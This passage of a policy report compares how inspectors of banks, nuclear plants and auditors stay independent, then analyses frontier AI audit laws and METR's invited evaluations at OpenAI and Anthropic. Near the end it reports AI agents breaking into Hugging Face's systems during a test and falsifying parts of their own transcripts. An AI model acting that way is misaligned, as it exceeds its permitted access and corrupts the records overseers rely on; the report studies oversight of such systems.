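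| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resident inspectors | Atomic Energy Act | Mainly license holders, through fees, within a budget that Congress approves | An office at the plant and the same access as regular employees |

A company owes the levy whatever the auditor finds, and it cannot give the work to someone more lenient. Congress has clear authority to charge the companies, so these levies are more secure than the one in Palm Beach County, where cities successfully refused to pay for the inspector general.

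A levy can still create dependence if companies can choose their regulator. In 2007, Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, changed its type of charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. An agency that depends on such fees loses income when a company leaves, much as a private auditor does when it loses a client, so a levy works best when the law assigns each company to one inspector.

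#### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies' financial statements. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each firm's audits, so they are more like Gujarat's back-checkers than its auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that the Board also decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. The levy protects the Board from the companies but not from the government, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its budget.

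The companies still choose and pay their own audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Instead, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had the audit committee, a group of directors who must be independent of management, hire and oversee the auditor and set its fee. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate.

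This gives a committee inside the company two protections that Baltimore's inspector general lacked: its own lawyer and the money to pay one. But the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. False accounts often harm shareholders, so the committee has good reason to want an honest financial audit. A factory's directors have less reason to want an honest pollution audit if the people harmed live downstream and own no shares.

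The Board's best-known failure was a leak of its inspection plans. Between 2015 and 2017, former Board staff who had moved to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the Board planned to inspect. One of their sources still worked at the Board and was looking for a job at KPMG. The firm used the lists to review and revise its working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. Neither the levy nor the right of access could protect against this, because surprise checks lose most of their value once a firm knows which audits will be checked. A waiting period before inspectors may join a firm they have inspected would reduce the temptation to leak, though it could make it harder to recruit people who know the industry.

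The Board has also struggled to get access abroad. For years, Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though the firms' clients sold shares in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those shares if the obstruction continued for three years. The authorities gave inspectors access in 2022. The threat appears to have worked because the companies valued American investors and the ban would have taken effect on a fixed timetable, without a new decision by a regulator.

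#### Examiners inside large banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners can ask for documents and question managers as problems develop. Federal law lets a bank show its regulator privileged legal advice without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes a common reason for withholding it.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley invited David Beim, an outside finance professor, to review the Fed's supervision of banks, according to Beim's testimony (Beim, 2014). His report, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), found that staff believed supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor described regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests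 of the industry they inspect: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim said that senior officers asked him to remove the remark because it embarrassed them, and that he refused.

The report also suggests how deference develops. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the report found that examiners depended on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. This makes some sense, because a cooperative banker can explain in an hour what might take a week to find in the files. But an examiner who depends on goodwill has a reason not to press an unwelcome finding, even if the law guarantees access and the bank does not pay the examiner's salary.

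Beim reported the opinions of staff, some of whom may have been judging their colleagues in hindsight after a crisis. His report cannot show how many problems examiners missed because of deference. It is still stronger evidence than an outside critic's complaint, because the New York Fed commissioned it and some of the criticism came from the Fed's own supervisors.

The concern remained in 2014, when journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while assigned to examine Goldman Sachs. She said that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding and then dismissed her. The New York Fed denied that her findings led to the dismissal, and a judge had already thrown out her lawsuit. *Senate Hearing 113-570* also refers to "troubling reports" from former employees about examination teams at other banks. Former employees may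 have grievances, but current ones risk their jobs by speaking publicly, so an inspectorate needs a confidential way for its staff to report pressure.

#### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC bases inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Its regulations have long required companies to give the inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, subject to the usual security and safety procedures. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

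Inspectors who spend every day at one plant learn how it normally runs, but may also start to see it as its managers do. A common remedy is to rotate inspectors to another site after a fixed period. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, the inspection manual chapter in effect since March 2025, only requires each resident inspector to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. It sets "no restrictions on the number of site assignments or total time in position" if the inspector's performance remains acceptable. NRC (2026) still listed this chapter as current in July.

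A week at another site gives inspectors something to compare their own plant with, but it is probably too short to weaken relationships built over years. Moving them permanently also has drawbacks. GAO's interviews with resident inspectors covered the effects on safety and recruitment of rotating many of them within a short period. The NRC can reduce the knowledge lost in a move by letting the old and new inspectors overlap, and NRC (2026) sets a normal handover of about three months.

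Gujarat's experience suggests that rotating auditors is a poor remedy for the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. Plants there had to change auditors after three years, but the next auditor wanted their business just as much. The NRC's inspectors do not have this conflict, because the companies' fees go to the government and do not depend on what a particular inspector reports. Rotation might do more for them, since the remaining danger is that they become too familiar with the companies they inspect.

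The NRC relies mainly on supervision to keep its inspectors objective. It defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year where feasible, and record the inspector's objectivity in an annual performance review. They are supposed to check whether the inspector verifies the company's information independently and supports findings with facts. Senior managers also ask the companies for feedback and must check whether any criticism is valid before acting on it. This feedback can expose a careless or hostile inspector, but a strict inspector may worry about what the company will say.

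Managers must also ensure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. The rule spares companies arguments over trivial faults, but some serious faults start small. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the cooling water. Resident inspectors worked at the plant while the damage grew.

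The NRC had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the owner's financial losses. Officials at headquarters made the decision, so rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it. Closing a plant is a strong sanction, but a regulator can be reluctant to use it because it costs the company so much. Smaller penalties that rise with each week of delay would be easier to impose.

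### Inspection without a warrant

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a much simpler inspection than those at banks and nuclear plants. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel operators sued the city in 2003, arguing that the inspections violated the Fourth Amendment.

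The Court agreed by five votes to four. It assumed that the inspections served a purpose other than ordinary criminal investigation, so the police did not necessarily need a warrant. But it held that a hotel must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing a penalty for refusing it, which the Court called precompliance review. Without that opportunity, officers could use inspections as a pretext to harass hotels and their guests. Hotels still had to keep the records.

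The Court described a procedure that would satisfy the Constitution. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to suspect a violation. A hotel that objects can ask a judge or an administrative law judge to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspects that someone will alter the records before the hearing, the officer can guard them until then. Inspectors can also make a surprise visit if they first get a warrant, which they can do without notifying the business.

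Los Angeles argued that letting hotels object at all would give them time to falsify their records. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, thought the procedure unworkable in a city with about 2,000 hotels. The majority expected few hotels to object and noted that the city had no evidence of regular refusals. That expectation is reasonable for guest registers, which are short and seldom incriminate the hotel. A company might object much more often to a demand for its internal safety tests.

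#### Closely regulated industries

The government has more freedom to inspect industries that have been closely overseen for so long that their owners cannot reasonably expect privacy. The Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so many businesses face similar rules that treating such rules as close oversight would have made the exception the norm.

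Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection program without warrants must meet three conditions:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to achieve the regulation's purpose;
- the rules make inspections regular and certain enough to replace the protection of a warrant.

The Los Angeles ordinance would have failed the last two. It did not limit which hotels officers could search or how often. By contrast, the mine inspection law that the Court had upheld required at least four inspections a year at some mines. Little writes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the decision appears to narrow the exception.

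The four industries do not include banks or nuclear plants, although the government supervises both much more closely than junkyards. The list does not rule them out, because it covers only industries the Court had recognized in earlier cases. Their licenses, the dangers they pose and their long history of inspection would all support similar treatment. The case for treating a newly regulated industry this way would be weaker, even if the industry were dangerous, because it would lack the history on which the Court relied.

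A legislature can avoid most of this uncertainty by providing the review that *Patel* requires. It could let inspectors demand records at any time, give the company a few days to challenge the demand before a judge, and make it a crime to alter the records while the judge decides. Routine inspections could follow a published schedule, and inspectors could seek warrants for surprise visits. Large companies can afford to contest every demand, so the law would also need to set a short deadline for the judge's decision and, as with public bodies, require companies to hand over undisputed records at once.

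A company can also consent to inspection in a contract with a private auditor. This usually avoids the need for a warrant but lets the company negotiate the terms.

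## What current laws give those who audit frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. New York has set up a public office to collect reports from the same companies, and the European Union has authorized part of the European Commission to test their models. These laws differ most in whether anyone outside a company may see its confidential records or use its models.

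The US state laws share many definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing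 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

### Checking promises and testing models

People use "audit" for two different examinations of an AI developer. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law. A model evaluation tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

Suppose a company's framework promises that it will ask each new model 100 expert questions about biological weapons before release, and will add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly. A compliance auditor needs the test results, their dates and the record of the release decision. If the model answered 58 correctly and the company released it without adding safeguards, the company kept its promise and passes the audit. An evaluator would put the questions to the model directly, and might find that it answers 75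 correctly with better prompts. Conversely, a company that released a model before finishing the test would fail the audit even if the model was harmless.

Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, wants assessors to do more than check compliance. They would also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards as a determined criminal would, and judge whether its framework is adequate for the risks. She thinks this last task is arguably the most important, and also the hardest because no authoritative standard exists. She also thinks that laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks create a perverse incentive to promise less.

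Compliance audits are still worth having. A company in a hurry to release a model may skip its own safety test, and an auditor can discover this without deciding how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards. But a compliance report that finds no violations is weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if the company wrote the rules.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and pay a fee from January 1, 2027. The duties to adopt a framework and to hire an auditor every year start on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have no earlier year to examine for compliance with the Illinois framework rules. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

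The audit covers the law's whole section on frameworks and transparency, not just the framework. The audit report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain what information the auditor reviewed.

#### Choosing and paying the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The developer may not hire a firm if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. No public body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice.

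These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so a firm that owns no shares in the developer but earns most of its income from advising it on other matters might argue that it has no such interest. The Act sets no limit on how many years a firm may audit the same company, and no waiting period before an auditor may take a job there. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but this will help readers only if the developer does not redact them.

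#### What the auditor may see

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable for files that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they make it harder for an auditor to recheck a calculation or prove later what a document contained.

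The Act does not mention auditors using the model or interviewing employees. An auditor could still argue for some testing, because the section under audit prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor may need to repeat a test to learn whether a published result is true. The developer could reply that a model is not "materials," or that the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Unless the attorney general or a court adopts the auditor's reading, auditors will probably work mainly from documents.

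The right of access is also hard to enforce. The auditor has no subpoena power and cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can seek its main civil penalties. Those penalties, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to a developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required." That wording may cover a developer that withholds necessary records, but the developer could argue that the audit took place. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so slow cooperation may go unpunished for some time. A contract could give the auditor stronger rights, but the developer would have to agree to them.

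Legal privilege may cause further disputes. The law firm Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in their audits, and warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators. Federal law lets banks show privileged advice to their regulators without losing the privilege. The Illinois Act has no similar protection for advice shown to an auditor, so a developer has a legitimate reason to withhold its lawyers' advice on whether a model was ready for release.

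#### What the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law, and to the attorney general. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

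DLA Piper finds no explicit right in the law for any state body to see the unredacted audit report, and the text supports that reading. The developer gives the state a redacted copy, and a separate clause lets the two offices request access to the report, but again "with redactions." Cooley's summary says the developer gives the state "the audit report," without mentioning the redactions.

The Act's public records rules are the best argument for a broader right, but they only protect documents the state already has. They exempt unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from disclosure, so legislators evidently expected that the state might receive some, perhaps because a developer volunteered a report or the attorney general obtained one in a lawsuit. The rules do not give officials a right to these documents, so the attorney general may have to judge whether a redaction was necessary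 without seeing the redacted text.

Employees may be the state's best source of missing information. The Act protects employees who handle safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to state officials. Because the Act defines the people it protects as employees, the protection does not clearly extend to the outside auditor's staff. The developer can also bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the Act does not expressly exempt warnings to the state.

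### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Schwab points out that a company can comply by using either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants."

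The law places a new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT receives reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every quarter, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. The governor announced in December 2025 that the office "will assess large frontier developers" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*), but the Act mentions assessing developers only in the sense of charging them for the office's costs. It does not authorize the office to inspect a company, demand its internal records or test its models.

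The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act only requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

DIGIT may be able to recover some of this through its own rules. It can decide what information a developer's disclosure statement must contain, and may consider further "reporting or publication requirements," including for information about an incident after it happens. It could probably use these powers to demand detailed written answers, but a rule letting inspectors into a company's computer systems would be much harder to justify under them.

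#### Money and staff

Large developers pay the office's direct and indirect costs in pro rata shares, and none may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without registering and paying. The state legislature imposed this charge itself, so the charge avoids the weakness of the Palm Beach County levy. The Act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, which could cause disputes among a handful of companies of very unequal size. The penalty for failing to register is also small, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the rule against unregistered companies.

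The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* ("New York tightens control over AI"), but officials have not announced how many people the office will employ. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time hire came in September. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies him as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, and adds that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. Schwab thinks the office lacks the necessary expertise. Lawyers and compliance specialists may be able to check whether reports are complete, but not whether a developer's test results are believable.

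New York hopes to get some of that skill from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital. The RAISE Act does not give the center a right to use unreleased models, so it will have to test public versions or ask developers for permission.

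The attorney general can seek the same maximum penalties as in Illinois for missing reports, misleading statements or a breach of the developer's own framework. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT itself can impose only the registration penalties, after notice and a hearing.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Cooley confirms that it doesn't require an independent audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million, even for repeat violations. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

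Two California bills from 2025 dealt with private auditors. SB 813, in its early form, would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defense against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll in a state registry and let people report their misconduct. Neither bill would require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. A registry could still be useful alongside an audit requirement like Illinois's, because a developer looking for a lenient auditor would at least have to choose from a public list. SB 813's defense would give developers a strong reason to seek certification and certifiers a strong commercial reason to grant it.

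### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws that lets a public authority test a developer's model without the developer's agreement. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models themselves and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice adds evaluations by independent outsiders, with some exceptions, but the developer normally selects the evaluators.

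The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act set out what it can do:

1. The Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If this does not settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.
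3. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf.
4. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

Since the Commission appoints the experts, they do not need the developer's approval to be hired again. The Commission must give legal grounds, reasons and a deadline for its request, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. These provisions do not mention inspections of company premises. Evaluations are also occasional, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. A developer that answers document requests fully and attracts no warnings may never have an outsider from the AI Office test its model.

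Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to give access to its model, answering an information request incompletely or misleadingly, or breaching the main rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can present its case before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

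The AI Office is not a separate legal body. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and it sits in the department responsible for digital policy. The Commission appoints its head, employs its staff, signs its contracts and supplies its lawyers and money. The office therefore depends on the Commission rather than on the developers, unlike an inspector general, who works inside the agency under audit. But the Commission also promotes European AI investment and conducts trade relations with the United States, where the largest developers are based. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute could decline to open an evaluation, and the Act gives the AI Office's head no protected term that would help them resist.

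### Federal bills and the White House accord

No US federal statute requires audits of frontier AI developers, though some members of Congress have proposed one. Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), separates two examinations that the state laws do not clearly distinguish.

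Its annual "compliance audit" resembles Illinois's. A large developer would hire a third party to check whether it followed its own framework. For this purpose, a developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded company with few customers could therefore qualify.

The "assessment" would go further, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. An independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. To get a license, the organization must show that it is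 independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Of the American texts, the bill comes closest to Schwab's judgment of adequacy, and the assessment may involve testing models if the organization's methods require it.

The bill also has an unusual provision to deter lenient audits. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk reduction. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict even when they fear losing a client. The deterrent is limited, because a failure may become visible only after an accident, and people can disagree widely about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe. Verifiers might also protect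 themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to spot.

An Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would issue the licenses. The Under Secretary could use regulations to raise the thresholds for coverage, but the bill does not give the power to lower them. The bill also provides for secure submission of the verifiers' reports and for sending some reports to state attorneys general who ask to take part.

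DLA Piper describes another federal proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It too would have the government license verification organizations, which large developers would hire. Virginia has enacted a law directing officials to study whether such a system is feasible. If Congress passes an audit requirement, it may replace the Illinois one in practice, because the Illinois Act lets developers comply instead with a federal law that state officials designate, if its audits and incident reporting are substantially equivalent.

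On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. New York and California penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and Illinois will do the same. A company could therefore give its promise legal force by writing it into its framework, but the risk of penalties gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

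### The public offices' own powers

The three state and EU offices that enforce these laws are outside the companies they watch, so developers cannot dismiss the offices' staff or block their purchases. The offices depend on governors, legislatures, attorneys general or the Commission. Illinois and New York have protected their offices' funding best. Illinois can recover a past deficit from developers if it underestimates the cost of administering the law. Neither state's Act guarantees its office separate lawyers, staff or contracting powers, or protects the head of the office from dismissal.

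The private auditor in Illinois has its own lawyers and employees and can sign its own contracts. But the developer controls its fee and whether it is appointed again the next year, which weakens its independence. The table leaves out the federal bills and the White House accord because they create no legal duty.

| | Illinois | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | A private auditor, every year from 2028 | No required auditor; DIGIT reviews reports | No required auditor; the state receives reports | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints, case by case |
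| Kind of examination | Compliance audit | None required | None required | Document review and model evaluation |
| Who chooses and pays the examiner | The developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | The Commission |
| Access owed | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules; the state gets a redacted report | Required reports and disclosures | Required reports and disclosures | Documents, information, the model and its source code |
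| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; unclear for a partial refusal | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, for missing or false reports | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who goes to court for the public office | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission's lawyers |
| Staff and contracts | No separate powers in the Act | No separate powers in the Act | No separate powers in the Act | The Commission's |
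| Public office's funds | Levy on large developers | Levy on large developers | No levy on developers | EU budget |
| Protected head | No | No | No | No |

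## How far AI auditors have depended on developers' cooperation

Outside evaluators have examined frontier AI developers several times, mostly because a developer invited them. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and no American state law yet gives an outsider a clear right to use an unreleased model. These voluntary examinations are therefore the best evidence of what an AI auditor needs and how much of it developers will provide.

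### What only the developer can supply

To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator needs a version without the filters that block such requests, as well as the filtered version to test the safeguards. Explaining why a model misbehaved may also require internal logs, training records and interviews with the people who built it. The Decoder's "After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations" reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

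The developer also controls the computing capacity for this work. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's investigators had so much material that they used one of OpenAI's models to analyze it. Safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI let the investigators work without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' per-minute text limit tenfold over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days.

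A developer can leave things out without the evaluator noticing. An evaluator who queries a model over the internet sees only the answers, and cannot easily tell whether they come from the model the company plans to release or from a more cautious version. It is also hard to tell what is missing from records that the developer selects. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board.

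To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of this size can reveal small gaps. If 3% of all messages had no matching transcript, an auditor would have less than a 5% chance of matching all 100. But the check requires complete records of the board, and those had also come from OpenAI. METR could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it lacked the direct access that Baltimore's inspector general had before 2026.

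Even an honest developer may supply a faulty record. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts.

### METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. A METR team also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the staffing and interviews at Anthropic, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* gives the length of the work.

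| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, July 29 to August 16, 2026 | About 11 weeks, mid-August to late October 2026 |
| Evaluators | Three people | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Evidence supplied | Message board records, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | Internal data on model tests, computing, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews |
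| Developer's control over the text | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had and whether findings depended on it |
| Kept from the public | Some figures, details of the main model's training, and all but 30 direct excerpts from agents' reasoning | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
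| Payment | None, apart from free computing credits | None, apart from free computing credits |

OpenAI strongly influenced what the investigation covered. It set the dates, and the seven agreed questions covered the agents and their behavior during the incident, but not how training had produced this behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents had acted as they did.

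OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the assessment by METR and Redwood informed the company's analysis, and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so METR's work is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

OpenAI had planned for two days of work, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. METR reported that, apart from redactions it described in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR takes no payment from developers, so a wish for fees cannot explain the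 worry. An evaluator with no right of access depends on developers to invite it back, much as the New York Fed's examiners needed the goodwill of bankers.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but not most of the key evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would disclose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

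Access to private documents still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

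METR has criticized Anthropic even though it depends on the company's invitations. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and for another review in March 2026 (METR, 2026). In May, METR found that a different Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly worded questions. Anthropic invited METR back three months later.

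This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but weak evidence about other developers, because a company that dislikes criticism may never invite a strict evaluator. METR's examination also had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

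### Government evaluators

The US and British governments' AI institutes have also relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The announced terms covered models, but not the training records and internal logs that an incident investigator would want.

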